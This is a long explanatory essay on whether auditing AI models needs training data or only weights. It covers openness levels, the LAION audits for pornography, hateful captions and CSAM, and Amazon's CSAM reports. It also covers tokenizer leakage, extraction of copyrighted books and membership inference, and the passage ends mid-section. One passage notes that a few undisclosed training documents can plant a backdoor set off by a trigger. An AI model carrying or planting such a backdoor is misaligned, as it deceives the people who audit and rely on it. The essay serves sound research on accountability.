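# Does auditing an AI model require its training data, or are the weights enough?

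## What does an audit need to see, and what does releasing only the weights leave out?

An AI audit examines an AI system, its data or its developer's claims against a stated question or standard. An auditor might check whether a model treats men and women alike, whether it deceives its users, or whether its developer has obeyed the law. What the auditor can establish depends a good deal on what the developer provides. Many developers now let anyone download a model's weights but withhold its training data, and researchers, companies and campaigners disagree about how much the missing data matters.

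*Training data* is the text, images or other material from which a model learns. The public can download only the *weights*, the numbers that the model learned in training and that a computer needs to run it.

### How training turns data into weights

Before training, a language model is a long chain of arithmetic whose weights hold arbitrary starting values. Training adjusts those values by repeating a short routine, and Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, describe one run of it in unusual detail. Their model, Open-1B, has 1.61 billion weights. Their software draws documents from several sources (web pages, code, mathematics), joins them into one stream and slices the stream into windows of 4,097 tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. Training then goes through the windows in batches:

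1. The model predicts each next token in a window from the tokens before it.
2. The software compares the predictions with the real text and calculates, for every weight, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error.
3. It moves every weight a little in the better direction and goes on to the next batch.

In its simplest form, the last step subtracts from each weight a small constant times the slope of the error, averaged over the batch. Nobody can run the process backwards, partly because countless different batches would give the same average. Each adjustment is also added to all the earlier ones, much as a bank balance reflects every payment without listing any. The quantity of data is another reason. According to *More than open*, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), Ai2's Olmo models have 7 or 32 billion weights and were trained on up to 5 trillion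 tokens. At 5 trillion tokens, even the larger model was trained on more than 150 tokens per weight, so it cannot hold a full copy of the data.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that people can extract some training data from a model by querying it. If the model reproduces a long passage word for word, that passage was almost certainly in its training data, but its failure to reproduce a passage doesn't show that the passage was absent.

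### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

Developers release models at roughly three levels. The examples below are mostly those that Donaghy and colleagues give.

| Level | What outsiders get | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Answers, through an app or a programming interface | OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini |
| Open-weight | The weights, to run, inspect and train further | Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi, DeepSeek, Zhipu's GLM |
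| Fully open | Weights, training data and training code | Ai2's Olmo, the Swiss Apertus, Marin, EleutherAI's Pythia |

The term "open source" is ambiguous here because people apply it to both of the table's lower rows. In *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus criticized the *New York Times* for applying it to a Meta model released only as weights, which he compared to releasing a cake without the recipe. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires a developer to release the weights, the code, and either the training data or a detailed account of how it built the data, as it explains in *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026). A model can therefore meet the OSI's requirements without being fully open in the table's sense, a compromise that is still disputed.

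Real releases also fall between the rows of the table. Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* treats openness as a separate gradient for each of data, code, weights and documentation, and does not name one correct level for every system.

### How rare is it to publish the data?

Developers of the best-known open models very rarely release the data recipe that the OSI asks for. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), in its September edition, lists sixteen notable open releases, and none of them includes it. Mozilla did the count itself in August 2026, and its heading gives no criterion for choosing the sixteen other than "notable". The ten conditions printed beneath the count come from the OSI's older definition for software and don't mention training data. The requirement for a data recipe comes from the separate Open Source AI Definition. The count is best read as a description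 of prominent releases, not as evidence that no developer publishes data.

Some developers release more than the weights. In its introduction, Mozilla praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing weights, data and training code, a description that fits Apertus. Olmo and Marin belong in the same class. Spanz and Praas (2025) single out Apertus and Olmo 3, along with Ai2's Molmo 2 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3, for publishing much broader training recipes than most open models. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025), who run the European Open Source AI Index, score models on fifteen features of openness. In the August 2026 version of their list, Apertus and Olmo 3 rank near the top, and Kimi, GLM and Qwen rank far lower.

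A broader measure is less stark, though the trend is downward. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Their annotators examined 2,875 models, drawn from the 200 most downloaded in each week between June 2020 and August 2025. The share of downloads going to models whose training data the developer had both disclosed and made available fell from 79.3% up to 2022 to 39.8% in 2025. Over the same period, the share going to models with undisclosed data rose from 9.8% to 43.1%.

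The figures of forty per cent and none out of sixteen measure different things. Longpre and colleagues count everything people download, and in 2025 nearly a quarter of that was still text classifiers and related tools, which are very different from the large chatbots that most of the policy argument is about.

Developers that publish a model's weights don't always disclose much else about it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored thirteen companies out of 100 and found that training data was among the subjects they disclose least about. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open-weight developers, averaged 30, while IBM and AI21 Labs, which also release the weights of their flagship models, averaged 81. A permissive licence is no better a guide to what a developer discloses. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) says in *The AI Era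 Arcs Toward Openness* that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report have an OSI-approved licence, but that this does not mean they meet its definition of open source AI.

### Four things an audit may be asking

Whether the missing data matters depends on the audit. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) describes an audit as weighing the available evidence against a specified claim, within a stated scope and by stated criteria. Different claims need different evidence, and most audits of a model pursue one or more of these questions:

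- What does the model do?
- Why does it do it?
- What went into it, and was any of that illegal, private or under copyright?
- Is the developer's account of the training true?

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), "black-box" access means putting questions to a system and reading the answers, "gray-box" access adds a partial view of its workings, and "white-box" access adds the weights and all the intermediate calculations. By this definition, anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to the model itself. The paper puts training data in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, together with source code, documentation and logs. But *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts training data as part of white-box access. So when a developer announces that outsiders have carried out a white-box audit, the term alone doesn't establish whether they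 saw any training data.

### An invented example: the hiring model

Suppose a company sells a model that reads job applications and scores each from 0 to 1. Women complain that it scores them lower than men. The company has published only the weights.

Finding out what the model does is the easy part of an audit, and it doesn't require training data. An auditor can run several thousand applications through the model and compare the average scores of men and women. If men average 0.62 and women 0.54, the difference, called the demographic parity gap, is 0.08. That alone does not show that the model reacts to sex, since the women in the sample might have had fewer years of experience. So the auditor also submits each application twice, changing only the first name. If "Daniel" outscores "Danielle" on an identical CV, the name is causing the difference. The auditor could run both tests through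 queries alone, but having the weights is better because a downloaded copy does not change and the company cannot withdraw it. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position* that researchers who test a model through a company's interface often cannot verify which version they are testing, and that the company can monitor their use or cut it off.

To investigate why the gap occurs, an auditor with the weights can examine the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an application, and search for a pattern that tracks the applicant's sex. If suppressing that pattern closed the gap, that would be good evidence of how the model produces it. The auditor still wouldn't know where the pattern came from. The model may have learned it from past decisions in which recruiters favoured men, or from general web text long before it processed a CV.

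With the data, the auditor could count how often recruiters had turned down women whose qualifications matched those of successful men. The auditor could also trace particular outputs to particular documents, using a tool like OlmoTrace, which Ai2 offers with Olmo 3. The most informative experiment would be to remove the suspect records, retrain the model and measure the gap again, which takes the training code and a lot of computing power as well as the data. Marcus complains that nobody can run this kind of experiment on an open-weight model to find out whether it would be safer without the Reddit posts.

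Suppose some applicants suspect that the company trained the model on their old CVs without permission. An auditor with only the weights can prompt the model with the first lines of a CV and see whether it supplies the rest, or try membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given item was in the training data. Either method might turn up a strong lead, but neither can prove that the company didn't use the CVs. An auditor with the data can answer the question in minutes with a text search, at least for unaltered copies. Researchers could look for illegal pictures in the LAION image datasets only because LAION had published its lists of links.

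Finally, the company states that it deleted all names from the CVs before training. If the model reacts sharply to first names, that casts doubt on the claim but does not refute it, since the model could have learned about names elsewhere. Inspecting the data would settle the matter only if the auditor could verify that these are the files the company used.

Donaghy and colleagues explain why, even when a developer releases all the training files, retraining on them and comparing the results can't prove the developer's account. Computers round off after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ in its last digits from a + (b + c), and different chips add in different orders. These differences accumulate over a full training run, so even an honest repetition ends with slightly different weights. A dishonest developer can therefore blame rounding for a mismatch caused by undisclosed documents,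 and a few of those are enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off. Donaghy and colleagues built Open-1B so that an outsider can replay any single training step and get exactly the same digits, which is a much stronger form of disclosure than publishing the files.

### Who holds what

Much of the disagreement about training data comes from people having different questions in mind.

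Ai2 maintains that accountability requires open data. Its *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) argues that researchers need a model's data, code and training process to investigate its behaviour and assess claims about its safety, and that trust should come from independent examination of that evidence instead of a developer's assurances. Marcus agrees, arguing that regulators cannot inspect an open-weight model's data for bias, copyrighted works or instructions relevant to bioweapons.

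The opposing view is that the weights are enough for the most important tests, since an auditor can run the model to see whether it discriminates or lies. Goyal and colleagues come close to this view but do not adopt it. They compare what auditors gain from deeper access to a model, more computing power and more "data", by which they mean more queries to the model. They conclude that conventional fairness audits benefit more from computing power and queries than from deeper access, but they consider deeper access more important for detecting manipulation and lies. They do not vary access to training data.

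Other people accept that auditors need the training data but don't think the public does. In an arrangement called confidential inspection, a company could let chosen auditors examine the data under restrictions, without publishing private or copyrighted material. *Frontier AI Auditing* leans toward this view. It argues that third-party evaluators may need access to training data and other internal records to answer high-stakes questions. This access is "currently highly limited", it says, and will matter more as auditors exhaust what they can learn from querying the model.

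Some researchers doubt that data, open or not, brings accountability by itself. In an abstract posted by The Living Library, Widder, Whittaker and West argue that talk of "open" AI often distracts from the industry's concentration in a few firms, and they examine labour and computing power as well as data to assess what openness can provide. Tan and colleagues share the doubt but agree with much of Ai2's case. They hold that outsiders cannot verify safety claims without the training data and post-training methods, but that publishing everything would still leave most people without the means to use it. They propose public funding, and public institutions that host and maintain models and answer to citizens for them.

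## What did the LAION audits find by examining the data?

LAION, a non-profit that makes datasets for AI research, publishes lists of links to web images with their captions. The developers of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, trained it on parts of these lists. Anyone could download the lists, and three audits between 2021 and 2023 found that innocent search terms returned pornography, that some captions were hateful, and that some links led to child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

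### How LAION built its lists

LAION wanted a public substitute for the data behind CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a caption fits a picture. OpenAI had released CLIP's weights but not the 400 million captioned images it was trained on. Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021), in *LAION-400M*, describe how they assembled a list of about the same size:

1. They took web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and picked out every image with alt-text, the description that a web page supplies for people who cannot see the picture.
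2. Their software downloaded the images and dropped duplicates, very small files and captions of fewer than five characters.
3. CLIP converted each image and each caption into a list of numbers, u and v. The software calculated their cosine similarity, (u · v) / (|u| |v|), which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. It kept pairs that scored 0.3 or more, a cut-off the team chose by inspecting examples.
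4. The software used CLIP again to filter out illegal content and to tag the remaining images as "NSFW" (not safe for work, which mostly means pornographic), "unsure" or "unlikely".

The result, LAION-400M, has about 414 million entries, each with a link, a caption, the tag and a few measurements. LAION provided a public search page but did not distribute the pictures, so anyone training a model had to download them from the original sites.

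The similarity test measures only whether the caption fits the image. A pornographic image with an accurate caption passes easily, so excluding such images depended on the filters in the last step.

### The 2021 audit: searching, then counting

Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, started with LAION's search page, where everyday words such as "aunty", "Asian" and "big" brought up pornography, some of it violent. The search software might have caused this, so they also downloaded the whole list and counted.

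The audits found 34,516 entries with "Desi", a word for people of South Asian origin, in the caption. Of these, 11,782 (34%) also had a sexual or related term in the caption or link. LAION's filter had tagged only 164 of those 11,782 as NSFW and 9,327 as unlikely to be NSFW. Such terms also appeared in 28% of entries for "Latina" and 16% for "Nun". LAION had said that less than 1% of the whole dataset was NSFW and that its tagging was cautious, more likely to flag harmless entries than to miss NSFW ones.

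But the keyword list was crude. Its seven terms included "hot" and "adult", which also appear in captions for food and clothing. If the software matched letters inside longer words, "hot" would also have matched every link containing "photo". Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that a serious filter would need much more sophisticated techniques. I would therefore not treat the 34% as an estimate of how much was pornographic, but the searches did show that ordinary words led to such material.

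Birhane and colleagues also tested the 0.3 cut-off on a photograph of the astronaut Eileen Collins. CLIP gave 0.28 to a caption calling her an astronaut and 0.31 to one calling her a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit, so LAION's rule would have discarded the accurate caption and kept the sexist one. Because they chose this example to make a point, it shows that the rule can fail in this way, but not how often it does.

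Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, credit the audit with prompting better tagging in LAION's next release. That release is a list of 5.85 billion entries, and its English portion is called LAION-2B-en. They kept offensive entries in the list, with tags, so that researchers could study them. They also recommended using the dataset only for academic research.

### Did the larger dataset contain more hate?

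Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, examined the captions instead of the pictures. They drew 100,000 captions from each of the datasets' 160 files, which gave them 3.2 million from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en. A classifier called pysentimiento then estimated the probability that each caption was hateful, targeted at particular people, or aggressive. Their measure, the Hate Content Rate, is the percentage of captions that score above a chosen threshold:

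Hate Content Rate = 100 × (captions above the threshold) / (captions sampled)

At a threshold of 0.5, the rate was 0.298% for LAION-400M (95% confidence interval 0.292 to 0.304) and 0.344% for LAION-2B-en (0.341 to 0.347). It is unclear what these figures measure, because Birhane and colleagues report them both for the "hateful" score alone and for captions that exceed the threshold on any of the three scores.

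The reported increase of about 12% comes from a deliberately cautious comparison between the bottom of the larger dataset's interval and the top of the smaller one's: (0.341 − 0.304) / 0.304 ≈ 12%. The central estimates give (0.344 − 0.298) / 0.298 ≈ 15%. The absolute difference is about five captions in every 10,000, but a rate of 0.344% across 2.32 billion entries means about eight million flagged captions.

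The classifier is a weak point. Its makers trained it to detect misogyny and racism, and Birhane and colleagues know of no research on how well it handles different varieties of English. In one of their examples, it gave a hate score of 0.902 to a headline complaining that Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants. Many readers would call that headline partisan rather than hateful. When only three captions in a thousand are flagged, even rare false alarms can make up much of the total. But if the classifier made mistakes equally often on both datasets, the gap between them would remain.

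It is less clear that size caused the gap, because LAION also filtered the larger dataset more loosely, lowering its similarity cut-off for English captions from 0.3 to 0.28 between the two releases. Birhane and colleagues mention this as a possible explanation. LAION published the similarity score of every entry, so a researcher could at least partly separate the two effects by discarding the entries below 0.3 and counting again.

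A developer who filtered the data with LAION's newer image classifier would have kept most of the captions that pysentimiento flagged as probably hateful. Among entries whose images the classifier rated as safe, 0.24% still had such captions. The audit's finding about filters doesn't depend on dataset size.

### Finding illegal images without looking at them

The law makes CSAM much harder to audit than captions. In *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), David Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, said people had long suspected that LAION's lists contained CSAM. Nobody had measured how much, partly because researchers are not allowed to search for such images. Thiel used hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files, so nobody on his team had to view the material.

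Microsoft's matching service, PhotoDNA, accepted about five queries a second by default. At that rate, checking all 5.85 billion links would have taken 37 years, so Thiel had to choose where to look:

1. He selected entries that LAION's own classifier had rated most likely to be unsafe, along with some chosen by keyword.
2. He sent the links to PhotoDNA, which fetched the images and compared them with known CSAM.
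3. He passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), whose staff may lawfully view such material, and they weeded out false positives.
4. Starting from the confirmed entries, he searched for their nearest neighbours, the images whose CLIP numbers were most similar. This produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates for PhotoDNA.
5. To find images that were not yet in any database, he ran a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety non-profit, and sent its top results to C3P.

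He also compared exact fingerprints in LAION's metadata with a database from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for reports of CSAM. An exact fingerprint no longer matches after any change to the image, whereas PhotoDNA can still match an image after small changes.

Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, reported many hundreds of known instances of CSAM, plus new ones that outside parties verified. He found more than 3,000 suspected entries, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’*, and 1,008 were validated. The validated entries amount to about one link in 5.8 million, but this is a minimum, because Thiel checked only a selection of the links and about 30% of those he tried were already dead. He guessed that the real number was two to five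 times what he had found.

Most of the CSAM that Thiel found was among entries that LAION's classifier had rated more than 90% likely to be unsafe. Developers could have excluded those entries, but they trained the first Stable Diffusion models on a broad cross-section of the data that included them. Thiel attributes those models' ability to generate CSAM partly to training on both adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children, so deleting the illegal links alone might not have prevented it.

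### Withdrawal and repair

LAION (2023) withdrew its datasets on 19 December, the day before Thiel's report came out. It later complained that it had learned of the findings from a Bloomberg journalist, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. Computer security researchers normally warn the publisher first, and an earlier warning would have let LAION remove the links before the news drew attention to them.

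Cleaning the list was awkward because, as Thiel explained to Hendrix, the public change log would show exactly which links LAION had deleted and so serve as a directory of CSAM. When LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024, it removed 2,236 links that matched fingerprints from C3P, Thiel and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity. It also removed about 65 million other entries that its filters had flagged as suspicious, which hides the 2,236 among them. People who hold old copies can compare the two versions and delete everything missing from the new one.

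LAION's count of 2,236 links covers only material that its partner organizations already knew about by July 2024, and it misses cropped or resized copies because LAION matched exact fingerprints. LAION calls the count an upper bound and says it refutes claims of many thousands of links, but Thiel's guess about the total, which includes images in no database, could still be right. However, LAION points out that many of the 2,236 links were probably dead.

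Human Rights Watch sent LAION 399 links to images that it believed exposed children's private information. LAION could confirm this for only some of them but removed all the links that matched.

None of this affected the copies of the dataset already in circulation. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes that an open dataset is hard to clean or stop from spreading when no central authority hosts it. The models could not be fully recalled either. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports that the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, but by Thiel's estimate people had already built thousands of other models from it.

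### What could outsiders learn about Amazon's data?

In 2025 Amazon, whose training data is closed, reported far more suspected CSAM than anyone had found in LAION-5B. According to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops*, the clearinghouse received 1.5 million AI-related reports that year, 1.1 million of them from Amazon's AI services. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that Amazon scanned data it had gathered for training, reported the matches and, by its own account, removed them before training any models.

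The reports were nearly useless to investigators. Amazon said the data came from external sources and that it had no details of where the images originated. Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's tipline, told Bloomberg that nothing could be done with the reports. Amazon told Engadget (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*) that it had warned NCMEC of this in 2024, when it set up the reporting channel.

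Pfefferkorn points out in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that none of Amazon's 380,000 AI-related reports involved AI-generated images. In July 2025 the *New York Times* had presented 485,000 AI-related reports, including Amazon's, as evidence of a flood of AI-generated CSAM. The misunderstanding lasted six months, until Bloomberg's reporters investigated. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that Amazon's reports contained neither the file nor its fingerprint. Amazon revealed that it had set its matching threshold so loosely that a high percentage of the matches were false.

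| | LAION-5B | Amazon's training data |
|---|---|---|
| How common was the material? | At least 1,008 validated links out of 5.85 billion | The number of reports alone cannot show this |
| Where did the images come from? | Every entry gives the web address | "External sources" |
| Were the matches genuine? | C3P checked them where possible | Many were not, by Amazon's account |
| Did the clean-up work? | Researchers with access can compare versions | The public has only Amazon's word |

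The 1.1 million reports and the 1,008 validated links are not directly comparable. Amazon may have had more data, a higher proportion of abuse material in it, or a much looser threshold for flagging that material, and outsiders cannot tell which.

Other closed developers disclosed even less about their data, though some were more helpful to NCMEC. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg they had found and reported potential CSAM in training data. Meta said it scans for such material but did not say whether it had found any, and Anthropic said it had reported none from its training data. McNulty described the other companies' reports as a "handful", but detailed enough for the police to use. NCMEC's later totals list more than 12,000 reports of CSAM in training data from companies other than Amazon, which is hard to reconcile with her description.

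Amazon's approach had one clear advantage for the victims. If its account is accurate, Amazon kept the images out of its models and never published a list of links to them. LAION's filters failed to keep the images out, and its method required publishing links.

### Should LAION have published the lists?

LAION-400M's licence let people use the dataset for almost anything. In 2021 Birhane and colleagues judged that the possible long-term harm of releasing it on those terms outweighed the benefits, and they suggested a licence limited to non-commercial research. The people in the pictures had not consented, and deleting a photograph from a website would not delete the copies that researchers had already downloaded.

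They nevertheless opposed withdrawing the dataset. Three retracted image datasets (DukeMTMC, MS-Celeb-1M and Tiny Images) remained easy to find on file-sharing sites, and researchers used them in hundreds of papers after their retraction. By 2023 Birhane's team was calling open access "a crucial prerequisite for independent audit and evaluation". That is compatible with their earlier position, since auditors can have access to a dataset without everyone else being allowed to build products from it.

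Thiel holds a similar pair of views. PetaPixel quotes him saying that training on a scrape of the entire internet "should have been confined to a research operation, if anything". But he told Hendrix that he could do his study only because LAION had been open about its data, and that he suspected other image generators had the same problem to varying degrees. He had expected people to blame open-source models for his findings, but thought it would be better to make closed developers' data auditable too.

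Google trained the first version of its Imagen model partly on LAION-400M. Because that dataset was open, outsiders could examine that part of Imagen's training data, but only that part. LAION took the public criticism for what the dataset contained.

I think the audits make a strong case for letting independent researchers examine training data, and a much weaker one for letting anyone download it. Thiel needed the links, the metadata and help from organizations that may lawfully view CSAM, but he didn't need the list to be public. Unrestricted access still has one benefit that is hard to replace. Researchers don't have to ask for the developer's permission, which a developer with something to hide might well refuse.

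To download Re-LAION-5B, users must state their affiliation and agree to use the data for research, but the licence is permissive and LAION only advises against commercial use. Access also costs money. Birhane and colleagues put the storage needed for LAION-2B-en at 6.2 terabytes, before any analysis. In 2021, they proposed that independent auditors confidentially inspect the datasets companies don't release and publish their findings.

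## How much can weights show without the data, and what can neither show?

In their 2021 audit, Birhane and colleagues also searched the weights of CLIP, LAION's filter, for signs of what was in the unpublished images OpenAI had trained it on. CLIP is made of layers of small computing units. A researcher can see what a unit responds to by starting with an image of random noise and gradually adjusting its pixels to make the unit more active. For unit 1,543 in one version of CLIP, this produced phallic shapes. The phrases that best matched the unit were sexual, as were many of the photographs that activated it most. Birhane and colleagues took this as indirect evidence of pornography in the unpublished dataset.

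The inference is reasonable, since a unit that specialized would be unlikely to form if CLIP's training data had contained almost no sexual material. But an auditor can't learn from the unit how many such images there were, where they came from or whether any were illegal. With LAION-400M, the same team could count the suspect entries and follow the links.

### What a vocabulary gives away

A language model's vocabulary also contains traces of hidden data. Before training, the developer runs a program called a tokenizer over a large sample of text, and strings that occur often enough become single tokens. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales (2026)* shows that the rare entries are the useful evidence. An odd string gets in only if the sample contained a lot of it, whereas common words end up in every vocabulary.

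OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the training data of these two open-weight models only in outline, as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, a post on the forum LessWrong, infers more about the data from the weights. Its author ranked the roughly 200,000 tokens in the vocabulary by the size of the numbers that represent each one in the model. Chinese phrases from pornographic and gambling websites ranked near the top of the non-English tokens.

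That shows only what was in the tokenizer's sample, so the author asked the two gpt-oss models and three versions of GPT-5, which use the same vocabulary, to translate about fifty of the phrases. A model receives each phrase as a single code number, so it probably can't translate one that wasn't in its training data. All five models recognized a phrase that means watching explicit videos for free, and none recognized several of the lottery phrases. The open weights thus helped an outsider learn something about GPT-5, a closed model.

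How the phrases got into the training data is less clear. The models did better on phrases that appear more often on the code-sharing site GitHub, where some projects contain spam or lists of words for moderators to block. So OpenAI may have trained on phrases from adult websites without training on the websites themselves. One commenter objected that many things affect the size of a token's numbers, although the translation test doesn't depend on why a token ranked highly.

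The phrases that the models failed to recognize also provide evidence about the training data. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) attributes such "glitch tokens" to a mismatch between the text used to build the tokenizer and the text used to train the model. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) reports that GPT models performed about 50% worse on these polluted Chinese tokens than on normal ones, as one would expect if OpenAI had built the vocabulary from dirtier text than it later used for training.

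### Getting whole books back

The strongest evidence that weights can provide is the training text itself. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They cut each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50 and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly:

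p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Each term is the probability of the correct next token. The product shrinks quickly. If the model gives every correct token a 90% chance, p is about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%.

By this measure, about 96% of the first Harry Potter book could be extracted from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Given only "Mr. and Mrs. D" and some help with the chapter headings, the model generated a nearly exact copy of the whole book. But most of the models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books.

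A control experiment shows that luck doesn't explain these results. Cooper and colleagues ran the same test on a novel published in 2025, after Meta had finished collecting Llama's data. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, no passage reached even a trillionth of the 0.1% threshold. The researchers could therefore also test models whose developers don't disclose whether they used Books3. They concluded that DeepSeek V1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 had been trained on at least parts of some of the same books.

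However, extracting a passage proves that the model was trained on that text, which does not always mean that the developer used a particular book. Microsoft's Phi 4 did not learn from whole copyrighted books, yet it could reproduce four short passages from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. They were famous quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a line from a speech by Barack Obama, which could have come from other sources in the training data.

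Failure to extract a book is even weaker evidence about whether a model was trained on it. Meta trained Llama on Books3, which includes *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the writers who sued Meta. But less than 0.4% of the novel could be extracted from any of the models. An auditor with only the weights might have concluded that Meta never used it.

The result also depends on how hard the auditor tries. Prompts of 50 tokens could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B, while prompts of 800 tokens could extract nearly 80%. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, which trains the model by rewarding it for reconstructing candidate texts. This consistently beat methods that only query the model, which suggests that weights hold more information about their training data than earlier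 tests had found.

### Estimating the recipe

Sometimes an auditor only needs to know roughly what kind of data a developer used. This is easier to work out when the developer fine-tuned an existing open-weight model (trained it further on new data), because the auditor can compare the weights before and after.

In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) used that comparison to pick public web documents that would push the weights in a similar direction. They then trained a model on these documents to test them as substitutes for the hidden data. When sorting news articles by topic, a model trained on randomly chosen documents was 65% accurate and one trained on the selected documents was 80% accurate, against a benchmark of 88%. The method found good substitutes even when none of the real training data was available to choose from. An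 auditor can use such substitutes to characterize the training data, but not to establish whether the developer used a particular person's CV.

*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimated the proportions in which a developer had mixed several data sources. In its best results, the estimated share of each source was off by an average of 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2. Both models are small and old by current standards, and the method also needs the weights from before fine-tuning, so it is far from being able to recover the data mixture of a large model trained from scratch.

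### Was this document in the training data?

Membership inference is meant to determine whether a document that the model has not memorized was in its training data. It relies on models' tendency to predict text slightly better if they were trained on it. In a typical version, the auditor measures how well the model predicts the document's words and flags the document if the score passes a threshold.

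An invented example shows why a flag can be weak evidence. Suppose that an auditor has 1,000,000 candidate documents, of which the developer used 10,000. The test catches 20% of the used documents and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

- True hits: 0.20 × 10,000 = 2,000
- False hits: 0.01 × 990,000 = 9,900
- Share of hits that are right: 2,000 / 11,900 ≈ 17%

If the false-positive rate were 0.1%, about 67% of the hits would be right, and if it were 2%, only about 9% would be, so the auditor needs to know this rate quite precisely. To measure it, the auditor needs documents that the developer certainly didn't use but that otherwise resemble the ones it did, and outsiders rarely know which documents those are. Documents written after the model's training are certain to be unused, but they also cover newer events, so the test may only be detecting their age. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot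 Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) concludes that such evidence is unsound as proof because nobody can establish its false-positive rate.

*Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* (2026) shows how a membership inference test can mislead. Researchers usually report performance as the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training item scores higher than a randomly chosen item from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. On LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded speech, membership inference scored 0.938. But a classifier that used only the sound of the recordings, without using the model, scored 0.998. The training recordings sounded different from the others, so the high membership inference score was no evidence that the model remembered anything.

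*Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) describes a further problem with near-copies. A document the developer never used may overlap heavily with one it did use, and a lightly edited copy of a used document no longer matches the original exactly. In such cases, it isn't obvious whether the document should count as used.

Fully open models allow fairer tests because researchers know exactly what data they were trained on. *CheckMIABench* (2026) takes Pythia models partway through training and compares documents they had already processed with documents that came later in the same run. None of the methods tested was significantly better than chance on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. *OLMo-Detect* (October 2026), a benchmark built on the data of Ai2's OLMo 2, matches used and unused documents on three characteristics and also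 covers later stages of training. The best method reached an AUC of 0.68. Curated mathematics was the easiest kind of data to detect, and the main patterns also held for OLMo 3 and for models from other developers.

The invented example therefore assumes a generous level of accuracy for the test. A test no better than chance would flag used and unused documents at the same rate, and only 1% of the documents it flagged would have been used.

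People who plan ahead can avoid the problem by planting a random string, called a canary, in a web page. A writer could generate 1,000 random strings, publish one on the page and keep the other 999 private. If the developer never used the page, the published string has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one the model predicts best, so the writer knows the false-positive rate exactly. Canaries don't help with documents that were already online without one.

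### What the data adds about causes

LAION's lists are public, so *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) could examine how closely gender bias in models follows bias in their training data. The researchers used software to find people in the images and label the perceived gender and ethnicity of nearly 200 million of them. Among images whose captions contained crime-related words, the share of people labelled Middle Eastern was about three times as high as in the dataset overall.

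They then compared bias in the data with bias in the models, using more than 2,000 social categories, such as "sailor" or "homeowner". To measure bias in the data, they took the images captioned with each word that showed only men or only women, and calculated the proportion showing women. For CLIP, they measured whether the word lay closer to pictures of women or of men in the model's internal numbers. For Stable Diffusion, they generated 100 pictures for each word and counted the women.

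A straight line through the results accounted for roughly 60–70% of the variation in model bias from one category to another. The statistic behind this figure is R²:

R² = 1 − (variation that the line misses) / (total variation)

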